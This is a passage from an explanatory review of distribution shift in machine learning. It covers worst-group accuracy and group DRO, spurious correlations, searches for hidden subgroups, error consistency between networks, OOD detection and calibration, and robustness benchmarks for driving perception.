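| Until it fits the training set | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |

On Waterbirds, average accuracy and worst-group accuracy rise together, but a 3.5-point gain in the average accompanies a 53-point gain in the worst group. On CelebA, the network with the highest average accuracy doesn't have the highest worst-group accuracy. The three CelebA networks' averages are within about a point of each other, so a reader can tell very little from them about how well each network classifies blond men.

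### Training for the worst group

The remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied is group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO. Standard training minimises the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimises the loss of whichever group has the highest:

minimise, over all settings of the network, max_g (average loss on group g)

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. At each step it takes a training example, raises the weight of that example's group (by more if the loss is high), and rescales the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network by an amount proportional to the group's weight. Groups on which the network currently does badly therefore have more influence on training.

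With the usual training settings, the algorithm raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 60.0% to 76.9% but left it at 41.1% on CelebA. A large network can fit every training example, so its training loss is close to zero in every group. The algorithm then has no worst group left to improve, even though the network still fails on new examples from the rare group.

Group DRO worked much better when the researchers stopped training early or strongly penalised large weights. A network that can't fit everything has to get some training examples wrong. Standard training sacrifices the rare group, because that costs the average least, while group DRO does not. After tuning each method, Sagawa and colleagues had these results, with average accuracy first and worst-group accuracy second:

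| Dataset | Standard training | Sampling each group equally often | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On Waterbirds, ranking the three networks by average accuracy gives the reverse of their ranking by worst-group accuracy. Group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by almost 28. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful an error is and how likely the rare group is to become common.

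The method needs someone to name the groups before training. The names can be imprecise, which hurts much less than overlooking a group entirely. In one experiment on CelebA, the researchers replaced the attribute "male" with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses, which made 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the four original groups was still 78.9%, compared with 86.7% with the right groups and 37.8% under standard training.

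### What later comparisons found

Many other remedies followed, and most comparisons of them come from researchers proposing a new one. An exception is *Change is Hard* (2023), by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, who tested 20 methods on 12 datasets and trained more than 10,000 models. In their main comparison, the methods had no group labels, as is usual outside research. Averaged across the datasets, worst-group accuracy was 59.9% for standard training, 64.5% for group DRO (using classes in place of groups) and 66.2% for the best method. Several methods did worse than standard training.

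The best methods trained a network normally and then retrained only its final classifier on balanced data. Yang and colleagues measured how much this kind of retraining helped under four types of shift:

| Type of shift | Change in worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| A feature is spuriously linked to the label | +8.1 points |
| One label is rare in training | +11.9 points |
| An attribute, such as a setting, is rare in training | 0.0 points |
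| An attribute in the test never appears in training | −0.4 points |

Progress since 2019 has addressed only some causes of failure. Rebalancing can make better use of features the network has already learned, but it can't supply features for something absent from the training data. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining on larger and more diverse image collections consistently improved worst-group performance, in line with the benefits of broad data for OOD accuracy.

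They also saved models throughout training on six datasets and compared rules for deciding which version to keep. Keeping the version with the highest overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy that was, on average across the datasets, 15.0 points below the best available. The loss ranged from 1.9 points on photographs of cats and dogs to 30.9 points on a set of chest X-rays. Keeping the version with the highest accuracy on its worst class lost only 1.8 points on average. This rule is easy to recommend because it needs only class labels, which a developer already has, and no group labels. However, it may not help a failing group that makes up only a small part of its class.

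Worst-group accuracy can hide errors too. A network could label more blond men correctly just by calling more men blond, but more of its "blond" answers would then be wrong. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is the share of a model's answers for a class that are correct. In medicine, that could mean catching more illness in a neglected group but also raising more false alarms.

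More recent figures suggest that some remedies depend heavily on group labels, even when they don't train on those labels. *SAGE* (2026) lists results for JTT, which trains one network, then a second with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. JTT's worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 81.1% when researchers have group labels for tuning and 40.6% when they don't.

Another weakness appears when the examples within a group change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) altered the make-up of the minority groups, for example by changing the mix of bird species. Most existing methods lost worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, and on CelebA one of the strongest fell by about 34.7%. Both papers promote competing methods, so they have reason to show the older ones at a disadvantage. But the definition of worst-group accuracy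 would lead us to expect the second result, since the guarantee no longer holds after such a change.

### A curve instead of a line

Even without any remedy, one might hope that improving a model for the majority also improves it predictably for the minority. Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy on the Curve*, tested this by training 500 models on each of six datasets, varying the design, the length of training and other settings. In their main set-up, 90% of the training data came from a majority group and 10% from a minority, while the OOD test was half and half. The two scores are therefore

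ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Majority accuracy counts towards both ID and OOD accuracy, so both can rise even if minority accuracy doesn't improve. If majority accuracy rises by 2 points and minority accuracy stays the same, ID accuracy rises by 1.8 points and OOD accuracy by 1 point. Liang and colleagues removed this overlap by plotting minority accuracy directly against majority accuracy.

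The models fell close to a curve that the researchers call a "moon shape". On three datasets without a spurious correlation, the bend was slight and disappeared on the probit scale, consistent with earlier work on accuracy on the line. On the other three, which included Waterbirds and a dataset of mostly indoor cats and outdoor dogs, the models' results still curved on the probit scale.

On part of the curve, models that did better on the majority did consistently worse on the minority. In an invented example, majority accuracy rises from 95% to 98% and minority accuracy falls from 45% to 38%, so ID accuracy rises from 90% to 92% while OOD accuracy falls from 70% to 68%. Further along the curve, both groups improve together. A developer therefore can't tell from ID accuracy alone whether the next improvement will help or harm the minority.

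Liang and colleagues ran a controlled experiment to test whether the spurious correlation causes the bend. They trained models on CIFAR-10 images to separate things that fly (birds and planes) from things on land (horses and cars), and varied how closely that label matched whether the image showed an animal or a vehicle. Every training set had 5,000 images with each label, and of those 10,000 images, 6,000 showed vehicles and 4,000 showed animals. The curve bent more when the correlation was stronger. Because these numbers stayed fixed, the result is good evidence that the correlation itself caused the bend.

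Because of the bend, someone who assumes a linear trend will also tend to overestimate minority accuracy. Choosing between two models by tossing a biased coin for each image gives accuracies on the straight line between the two models, but real models fell well below such lines.

A popular way to estimate OOD accuracy without labels has the same flaw. It relies on how often pairs of models agree on the new images, but models that share a shortcut agree even when both are wrong. Liang and colleagues found that this method overestimated accuracy when there was a spurious correlation and worked almost perfectly when there wasn't. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested a wider range of methods that estimate accuracy without labels and found that they failed on subgroups with strong spurious correlations but not on subgroups without them.

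Group DRO and two other robust training methods produced the same kind of curve on the cats and dogs dataset. Such a method may still help by moving a model to a better place on the curve. But the datasets that produced curves all have a strong link that somebody built in or selected, so they are better evidence of what shortcuts do than of how common shortcuts are.

### Searching for hidden groups

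Salaudeen and colleagues looked for harmful shortcuts in widely used OOD tests, where nobody had marked out the groups in advance. Their method, OODSelect, works in five steps:

1. Train many varied models on the same data and measure each one's ID accuracy.
2. Record which OOD examples each model gets right.
3. Split the models at random, with 60% for choosing examples, 20% for tuning the search and 20% for the final test.
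4. Decide how many examples to keep, S, and search for the S examples on which ID and OOD accuracy have the lowest correlation among the first set of models.
5. Measure the correlation on those examples among the final 20% of models, which had no influence on the choice.

The correlation here is a number from 1, for a perfect rising line, to −1, for a perfect falling one. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1, then gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

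correlation + λ × (S − Σ s_j)²

where the second term keeps the total weight close to S.

The researchers trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to detect whether an X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Across all the test images, models that did better on the first four collections also tended to do better on the fifth, with a correlation of 0.86. On a chosen subset of 55,000 test images, the correlation was −0.60, meaning that those models tended to do worse.

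For each dataset, the table gives the largest subset on which the correlation was about −0.3 or lower. The figures come from the paper's full results, which differ slightly from its main graph and give −0.46 for the X-ray subset. The last column uses only the models' rank order, so a few extreme models can't dominate it.

| OOD test | Correlation, all examples | Share of examples in subset | Correlation, subset | Rank correlation, subset |
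|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 77% | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Toxic comments | 0.98 | 47% | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tissue slides, one new hospital | 0.80 | 41% | −0.62 | +0.28 |
| Objects from a different photo collection (VLCS) | 0.95 | 30% | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, another new hospital | 0.99 | 27% | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 0.89 | 25% | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 6% | −0.30 | +0.35 |

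Salaudeen and colleagues say their conclusions also hold with rank correlations. This is true for most rows, but the rank correlation is positive at one hospital and on the sketches, so a few unusual models may have caused those two reversals. PACS is the weakest case, with a subset of only 250 images. The X-ray and toxic-comment cases are much stronger, and their subsets are too large to dismiss as oddities.

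### Did the search create the effect?

The obvious objection is that a negative correlation proves little when the researchers chose the examples to produce it. With only two models, such examples are easy to choose. Suppose both models are right on 60 of 100 images, only the better model is right on 20, only the weaker one on 10, and neither on the remaining 10. The better model gets 80 right and the weaker one 70. Removing 15 of the 20 images that only the better model got right leaves 85, of which the weaker model gets 70 right and the better one 65. The models' answers could differ by chance alone, with no shortcut involved.

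The results on separate test models are the best evidence that the differences weren't chance. If they were, examples chosen with one set of models wouldn't reverse the ranking of another set. Many of the models are closely related, however, so the researchers also chose examples with some families of networks and tested on others. The negative correlation on X-rays weakened but didn't disappear.

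Salaudeen and colleagues also ran two controls. Correlations stayed strongly positive on random subsets (0.84 for 55,000 X-rays), so shrinking the test set doesn't cause the reversal. On small sets of the examples that models most often got wrong, the correlation was close to zero, which they take as evidence that OODSelect doesn't just pick difficult examples.

That control is less informative for the smallest sets, because if almost every model gets all the hardest examples wrong, the models' accuracies barely differ and there is nothing to correlate. Larger sets make a better comparison. The correlation on the hardest X-rays dipped to −0.44 for 7,500 images, then climbed to 0.84 for 55,000. At the size of the main X-ray subset, selecting images by difficulty alone gives a strong positive correlation, while OODSelect gives a negative one.

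Wrong labels remain a possible explanation. A model that reads a mislabelled X-ray correctly is marked wrong, so better models would score lower on such images and OODSelect would tend to pick them. Another of the paper's results is some evidence against this. Among vision-language models with no specific training for the task, ID accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on the chosen X-rays. Mislabelled images should have lowered the scores of the better models in that group too, unless none of them could read X-rays well.

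It is also unclear what the chosen examples have in common. At the wildlife camera, the search picked out partly hidden bobcats and infrared pictures but left out bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight, which fits a shortcut based on lighting. In the X-ray subset, 68% of patients were in one category of pleural conditions (affecting the lining of the lungs), against 61% in the full set, and the mix of sex and race was different. These differences are too small to explain a reversal on their own. The researchers also asked AI models to describe the subsets, but the answers were unreliable. One answer for a collection of birds, cars, chairs, dogs and people was "x-ray or radiographic".

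The researchers held back models for the final test, but not images, so their results show only that new models repeat the reversal on the same X-rays. To test whether it would also appear on similar new X-rays, they would have to find a description of the subset using half of the images and check it on the other half. Without such a description, a hospital can't tell which future patients belong to the group that a model that is better on average would serve worse.

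## Are errors under shift the ordinary errors made more frequent, or different ones?

A network's error rate might rise from 1% on clear days to 11% in fog for either of two reasons. It may make its usual kinds of error more often because difficult images have become more common. Or it may fail on kinds of images it used to handle easily, because of factors that never mattered in clear weather.

### Four ways an error can arise

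| What changes | Example | Could an ID test have revealed the problem? |
|---|---|---|
| A hard case becomes more common | Partly hidden pedestrians in a crowded city centre | Yes, if the test set has enough of them to count separately |
| A shortcut stops working | A cow on a beach | Only if some test images break the shortcut |
| An object belongs to no training class | A horse-drawn carriage, for a detector that knows only motor vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians | Not if the test set contains none |
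| The sensor signal gets worse | A dirty lens | Only for kinds and degrees of damage that occur in the test set |

Crowded streets produce more of an error that the network already makes, so a developer who knows the miss rate for partly hidden pedestrians can estimate the effect in advance. But carriages are absent from the test data, so a network could miss every one without raising its ID error rate.

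Sensor faults can also go unnoticed in an ID test. Nagarajan and colleagues added a line to one colour channel of every CIFAR-10 image, regardless of label, and trained a network on the result. An ID test, with the same line in every image, would show nothing wrong. But when they made the line brighter, as a faulty camera might, accuracy fell by 27% or more.

### Why training adopts shortcuts

Even a single row of the table can cover several causes. Nagarajan and colleagues studied linear classifiers on tasks so simple that an object's shape always identifies it, and found two separate reasons why the classifiers still rely on the background.

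One reason is a geometric skew that affects the max-margin classifier, which uses the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Separating many examples takes larger weights than separating a few, probably because a larger sample includes more examples that are hard to separate. If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, the classifier can keep its weights small by using the background to classify most examples and using shape only as much as the few exceptions require.

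Let r be the size of the shape weights needed for the exceptions alone, divided by the size needed for all the examples. If the background is coded as +1 or −1, its weight w satisfies

1 − 2√r ≤ w ≤ 1/r − 1

When exceptions are rare, r is small and w must be large. With r = 0.04, w is at least 0.6. Reversing the background lowers the score of a typical cow on grass by 2w, so a cow that scored exactly 1 falls to −0.2 or lower, and the classifier labels it a camel. As r approaches 1, the upper limit forces w towards zero.

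The other reason is a statistical skew, which can arise even when the geometry alone would not make the classifier use the background. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, and at first every example has about the same influence. If the background matches the label in a fraction p of the examples, the early steps increase its weight in proportion to 2p − 1, which is zero when p is a half and 0.82 when matches outnumber exceptions by ten to one. With further training, the background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so going from 1,000 steps to a million roughly halves it.

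To isolate the statistical skew, the researchers made a dataset with equal numbers of matching and mismatched images, then repeated the matching ones until they outnumbered the mismatched ones ten to one. Repeating an image doesn't change the geometry, yet neural networks trained on the dataset with repeats relied more on the spurious feature.

A classifier could therefore mislabel the same cow on the same beach because of either skew, and the remedies differ. Repeating the exceptions until the groups are equal in size would remove the statistical skew but not the geometric one.

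### Images on which better networks do worse

Average accuracy can't show whether a better network fixes old errors or exchanges them for new ones. Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, looked at one image at a time. For each image, they plotted the chance that a network labels it correctly against the network's overall accuracy, using networks at different stages of training. They sorted the resulting curves into four types:

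- Easy images, which even weak networks get right.
- Hard images, which even the best networks get wrong.
- Compatible images, on which the chance of success rises in step with overall accuracy.
- Non-monotone images, on which better networks do worse over part of the range.

Some non-monotone images have ambiguous labels. In one photograph labelled "Dalmatian", only the better networks detect a football, which leads them away from the expected answer. The researchers built a dataset called CIFAR-10-Neg to show that ambiguity doesn't explain every case. To screen out bad labels, they took pictures from another collection with the same ten classes and kept only those that a fine-tuned CLIP model labelled correctly. From those, they chose the 100 pictures in each class on which several ResNet-18 networks had the largest falls in accuracy. As standard networks improved from 60% to 80% on CIFAR-10,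 their accuracy on these 1,000 pictures fell by about 20 points.

The researchers chose the pictures to produce this result, so it cannot be used to estimate how common such pictures are. But DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose them, had the same decline. Networks pretrained on ImageNet improved on both datasets, which suggests that the decline depends on training and is not inherent in the pictures. The CLIP filter may exaggerate this contrast, since it kept only pictures that one pretrained network could label.

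CIFAR-10-Neg counts against the simple account in which each image has a difficulty and each model has a skill, because under that account a more skilled model would be more likely to classify every image correctly. The overall relationship between ID and OOD accuracy can still be a rising line. Suppose ID accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. If accuracy on 900 of 1,000 OOD images matches ID accuracy, and accuracy on the other 100 falls from 60% to 40%, overall OOD accuracy still rises from 60% to 76%.

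Kaplun and colleagues found all four types among both ordinary and OOD images, although fewer of the sketches and other renditions were compatible. A falling curve isn't in itself a sign of shift, because many ordinary test images have one too.

### Do different networks fail on the same images?

If errors come from the images or from shared training data, different networks should fail together. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this with error consistency:

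κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two networks agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Two networks with 80% accuracy and independent errors would agree on 68% of images (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they agree on 90%, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A κ of 0 means they agree no more often than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

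Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks with people on three kinds of altered images, including silhouettes and line drawings. On all three, the networks agreed with one another more than people agreed with one another. The highest agreement (κ) for any pair was 0.793, between networks of different designs. On images that combined one object's shape with another's texture, a ResNet-50 had an average κ of 0.068 with people, compared with 0.331 between people.

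These numbers matter when one network is meant to back up another. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) shows that when two classifiers have equal accuracy, κ can be read as the share of answers that one copies from the other. If two detectors each missed 1% of pedestrians independently, both would miss the same person 0.01% of the time. With a κ of 0.8, that figure would rise to about 0.8%, so the second detector would add very little protection.

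κ also has limits as a measure. It can't be high when accuracies differ greatly. For a person with 95% accuracy and a network with 70%, it can't exceed about 0.22. It is also noisy, with an uncertainty range about 0.2 wide even for 400 images. Klein and colleagues reanalysed earlier results and found that the general gap between people and networks held up, but that many reported differences between networks were not statistically significant. A newer set of OOD images, *LAION-C* (2025), gave values of 0.15 to 0.45 between models and people, so the gap has not closed.

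Current vision-language models also repeat their own errors. In *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026), six models had to follow paths in images and list colours in order. Agreement between runs of the same model (κ) was 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time. Asking these models again is therefore a poor way to catch their mistakes.

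### What strong networks still get wrong

Agreement on which images are hard doesn't explain why, so some researchers have sorted the errors by hand. For *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), Vasudevan and colleagues had a panel of experts review 676 remaining ImageNet mistakes by two strong models. In 298 cases, the model's answer was acceptable or the original label was doubtful. The other mistakes included confusions between similar classes, unusual examples of a class, and spurious correlations, such as answering "desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse but no computer.

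Another picture showed a chinchilla, which has no class of its own in ImageNet, and the model classified it as "hamster". An ordinary test set can therefore contain objects from outside the training classes, and people can find them by examining the model's mistakes.

Peychev, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, automated the sorting of errors into types and applied it to 962 models. Accuracy strongly predicted the share of each type of error. The share of severe failures, meaning errors that none of their categories explained, fell quickly as accuracy rose. Models trained on more data made less severe errors than equally accurate models trained on less.

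This is encouraging, because it means the worst errors on ordinary images decline faster than errors overall. But the method's severity categories don't measure harm. It treats confusion between similar classes as minor, although confusing two similar road signs could cause a crash. It also puts an error with several possible causes in the least severe category, which may understate the role of shortcuts.

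Images that every network gets wrong are often mislabelled rather than hard. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet validation images that all 66 classifiers in one group got wrong. Among those with a clear verdict from human relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of the whole validation set. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several objects. Only 11% had a correct label and showed a single object.

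Shared errors therefore need checking before anyone treats them as a shared weakness. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every model misclassified, where chance would produce between 0 and about 3. The chance estimate assumes every image is equally likely to be misclassified, so the excess shows only that some images are harder than others. The paper suggests ambiguous images, biases from training and shared training data as possible causes. Guo's result is a reason to also consider wrong labels.

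### Does the network signal its errors?

An unfamiliar error does less harm if the car gets a warning before it happens. An OOD detector scores each image and flags those that score below a threshold. A simple detector uses the network's confidence in its top answer as the score, while others compare the network's internal features for the image with those for the training images.

More accurate classifiers are not necessarily better at detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 existing ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet with different methods, using 21 detectors and eight sets of OOD images. They measured AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random in-distribution image a higher score than a random OOD image. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy up to that of the original ResNet-50 (76.19%), with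 a rank correlation of 0.38. Above that accuracy, the correlation was −0.08.

The rise comes mostly from networks that developers had hardened against misleading pixel changes, and this hardening lowered their accuracy. The decline is so slight that there is almost no relation, and it varied greatly between detectors. Krumpl and colleagues attribute the decline to modern training methods that squeeze the network's features together, so that ID and OOD images overlap more. Because their study used a single architecture, it doesn't show whether larger networks detect unfamiliar images better. Earlier studies that varied the architecture found a positive correlation.

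Detectors also miss some unfamiliar things more than others. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested 40 detection methods, partly on a network that classifies skin lesions. Some test photographs had ink marks, which were absent from the training images. The Mahalanobis score, a widely used method, had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink. Most methods had a similar drop, though its size varied. Recolouring the same colour charts in other photographs helped to rule out other differences between the images as the cause.

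The Mahalanobis score divides each deviation from the training data by the usual spread in that direction. A deviation of 6 where the spread is 3 counts as 2, while a deviation of 2 where the spread is 0.5 counts as 4. Anthony and colleagues found that colour changes tended to lie in directions with a large spread, so the score discounted them. If driving networks have the same bias, looking nothing like the objects the network learned to find could make an obstacle less likely to be flagged.

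Another problem is that when hazards are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose a detector flags 90% of unfamiliar objects and mistakenly flags 5% of familiar ones. If one object in 100,000 is unfamiliar, then among a million objects the detector flags nine of the ten unfamiliar ones and about 50,000 familiar ones, which is too many for a car to brake for.

#### Confidence under shift

A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 90% of the images to which it gives 90% confidence. A network that is calibrated on ID data may not be calibrated elsewhere. Suppose a network identifies birds only by their background, and the background matches the bird in 95% of the ID images. If the network gives every answer 95% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated on those images. At a new site where only half of the backgrounds match, it would still be 95% confident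 but would be right half the time.

Earlier findings on calibration are mixed. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that modern networks tend to be overconfident, while Kaplun and colleagues cite one that large pretrained models are better calibrated on OOD data.

Veličković and colleagues examined what overconfidence does to perplexity, a common score for language models that combines confidence and accuracy. For a two-way choice with accuracy a and constant confidence c, the logarithm of perplexity is

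−a ln(c) − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A lower log-perplexity is better. A model with 99.9% accuracy and 99.9% confidence scores 0.008. If a shift cuts its accuracy to 90% but leaves its confidence unchanged, its score worsens to 0.69. A model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence scores 0.50, so perplexity would rank it higher even though it makes twice as many errors. In a study that followed a small language model through training, distribution shift was a key cause of such misrankings.

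A model can also make a confident error while its perplexity is low. The researchers prove that if a Transformer of a common type copies some endless sequence of bits with certainty, there must be other long sequences that it copies wrongly with almost perfect perplexity, which is averaged over the whole sequence. The proof concerns language models, and this averaging has no direct equivalent when a network labels a single object.

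### Separating more frequent errors from new ones

A developer with labelled images from both the original and the shifted conditions can roughly divide the increase in errors into the part caused by a higher share of hard cases and the part that isn't. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of nearby pedestrians and 10% of distant ones. On ordinary streets, 10% of pedestrians are distant, so it misses 1.45% overall. At a new site, 40% are distant, so it would miss 4.3% if nothing else changed. If it actually misses 9%, the change in the mix explains 2.85 percentage points of the increase and leaves 4.7 unexplained.

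The unexplained part may still consist of ordinary errors. For example, the "distant" pedestrians at the new site may be farther away than those on ordinary streets. Grouping pedestrians by distance in metres would then attribute more of the increase to the change in the mix of pedestrians. But finer groups contain fewer ordinary images each, which makes their error rates less certain. Some groups have no ordinary images, so the method can't assign them an ordinary error rate.

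Artificial shifts, such as added fog, allow a closer comparison than most natural shifts because the same picture exists with and without the change. An error on the foggy picture looks like an ordinary near miss if the network was barely right about the clear one, but if it was right by a wide margin, the fog has probably introduced a new problem.

When the images differ, researchers can compare which classes get confused with which. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, did this for people looking at distorted pictures and found that their confusions depended more on how difficult the distortion made the pictures than on its type. A mild and a severe version of the same distortion could therefore produce quite different mistakes. At least for people, distorting an image more can change the kind of error as well as the number.

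Similar confusions can have different causes. A network may call a cow a camel because of the sand behind it or because dust hides its outline. Placing the same cow on grass would test the first explanation, and removing the dust from the image would test the second, but researchers can only test explanations they have thought of.

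## Do driving perception scores predict performance in bad weather and on rare objects?

An image classifier chooses one label for a whole picture, but a car's perception software has to find an unknown number of objects and locate each one. Researchers therefore score it differently, and some kinds of failure barely affect the score.

### How detection is scored

An object detector draws a box around each object it finds, names the object's class and gives a confidence score. A box in a camera image usually counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps a labelled box enough. The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and a common threshold is 0.5.

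Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Including boxes with lower confidence scores tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) combines the two. Suppose a test set contains four pedestrians and a detector reports five boxes, which in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Precision is 1/1 when it finds the first pedestrian, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or 69%.

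Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision for each class. A class with few objects counts as much as a common one, so a failure on a rare class such as buses is more likely to show up in mAP than in overall accuracy. Objects outside the listed classes, such as horse-drawn carriages, don't count toward mAP, though a detector that reports a carriage as a truck loses precision.

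Many driving studies use nuScenes, a dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Its detection score (NDS) is

NDS = (5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, error))) / 10

where the sum covers five average errors in the objects found: position, size, orientation, speed and attribute (such as whether a car is parked). Half of the score therefore depends on finding objects and half on describing them.

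### Camera detectors on damaged images

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) tested 33 models that turn camera images into an overhead map of the surroundings. Three of the models also use lidar. The paper's benchmark, RoboBEV, corrupts nuScenes images in eight ways, each at three levels of severity. It simulates brightness, darkness, fog and snow, and it also applies motion blur, reduces colour, removes cameras and drops frames.

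Xie and colleagues report that clean scores correlate strongly with scores on the damaged images, but that better detectors don't necessarily keep a larger share of their clean score. They give each of 22 camera detectors' clean NDS and the share it kept under each kind of damage, and multiplying the two gives the damaged score. Here are five of the 22:

| Detector | Clean | Average over all damage | Darkness | Snow |
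|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse4D | 0.544 | 0.299 | 0.251 | 0.226 |
| SOLOFusion (full version) | 0.538 | 0.347 | 0.263 | 0.138 |
| BEVerse (smaller version) | 0.467 | 0.227 | 0.059 | 0.064 |
| PETR (VoVNet version) | 0.455 | 0.296 | 0.231 | 0.263 |
| DETR3D | 0.422 | 0.299 | 0.279 | 0.191 |

Sparse4D scores highest on clean images, 12 points above DETR3D, but the two score the same on damaged images. BEVerse also beats DETR3D on clean images, yet DETR3D scores almost five times as high as BEVerse in simulated darkness.

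Across all 22 detectors, the rank correlation between clean score and average score across all eight kinds of damage, calculated from these figures, is 0.71. For individual conditions, it is 0.61 in fog, 0.46 in darkness and 0.35 in snow. The snow correlation could easily be chance, especially since many of the detectors are versions of the same few designs. The clean ranking is therefore a fair guide to average performance under damage, but a poor guide to which detector will perform best in snow.

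The detectors' design partly explains the changes in rank. Some detectors estimate the depth of every pixel before placing objects on the map, and Xie and colleagues found that the performance of these detectors fell most when damage spoiled the depth estimates. But design doesn't explain all the changes, because the correlation between clean and average damaged scores is only 0.46 among the twelve detectors that don't estimate depth this way.

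A missing sensor can reverse the ranking of two models. BEVFusion, trained on cameras and lidar together, has an NDS of 0.714 with both, while a version trained on cameras alone has 0.412. When the researchers removed all lidar points except those in a 90-degree view ahead, the combined version fell to 0.334, below the camera-only one. Its mAP fell from 68.5% to 7.9%, although its cameras still worked. It apparently relied so heavily on lidar that it could make little use of the cameras alone. With the lidar intact and the cameras blacked out, its NDS was still 0.680.

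### Is simulated darkness like night?

These results come from artificially damaged images, so Xie and colleagues also tested a detector, FCOS3D, on real nighttime images. They trained it on daytime images from nuScenes. Its nuScenes Detection Score (NDS) was 0.387 on daytime images and 0.085 on nighttime images.

The drop in NDS understates how badly FCOS3D failed. The detector kept about a fifth of its NDS but only about a twentieth of its mAP, which fell from 30.5% to 1.6%. It had almost stopped finding objects correctly, and about nine-tenths of its remaining NDS came from describing the size, orientation and attributes of the few it did find.

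Adding simulated damage to the training images raised the night score from 0.085 to 0.125. Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the simulations are realistic, and the simulations do seem to capture something about real nights. But the improvement closed only 13% of the gap between day and night. The same kind of training had a much larger effect on the simulations themselves. It doubled DETR3D's score in simulated snow, from 0.191 to 0.383, and barely changed its score on clean images. Training on a benchmark's own simulations can therefore improve a detector's benchmark score much more than its performance in real conditions, and Xie and colleagues advise against using RoboBEV this way.

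They also checked realism by comparing the distribution of pixel values in simulated and real bad weather, and the two looked similar. This is weak evidence, because the same study found that changes in pixel values are a poor guide to how much scores fall. Motion blur hardly changed the distribution but lowered scores a lot, while fog and brightness changed it more and lowered scores the least. *RoboBEV* (2023), the first version of the work, also acknowledges that eight kinds of image damage cannot cover everything a car might encounter.

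### Lidar detectors

*Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) simulates fog in lidar data by multiplying the signal returning from an object at distance R by e^(−2αR), where α measures how thick the fog is and the 2 accounts for the pulse travelling out and back. If α is 0.01 per metre, an object 50 metres away returns 37% of its clear-air signal, and one 100 metres away returns 14%. When the signal from the fog is stronger than the weakened signal from the object, the simulated sensor records the fog instead.

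Kong and colleagues tested 34 lidar models on data with eight kinds of damage, including fog, snow, wet ground and interference from other vehicles' lidars. Some of the models detect objects, and others assign a class to every lidar point (segmentation). Much as with cameras, models with better clean scores often made fewer errors on damaged data, but the share of their clean performance that models kept was flat or even fell as clean scores rose.

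How well a design copes also depends on the dataset. This table compares the errors of GFNet, a segmentation model, with those of a standard model (MinkUNet), whose errors are set at 100:

| Damage | SemanticKITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 62 | 153 |
| Interference from other lidars | 199 | 45 |
| Average over eight kinds | 109 | 93 |

Under interference, GFNet makes twice as many errors as the standard model on one dataset and fewer than half as many on the other. Kong and colleagues attribute such differences to the sensors, since the lidar used for nuScenes produces far fewer points. A company that changes its lidar would therefore have little reason to trust an old comparison of which model performs best under interference.

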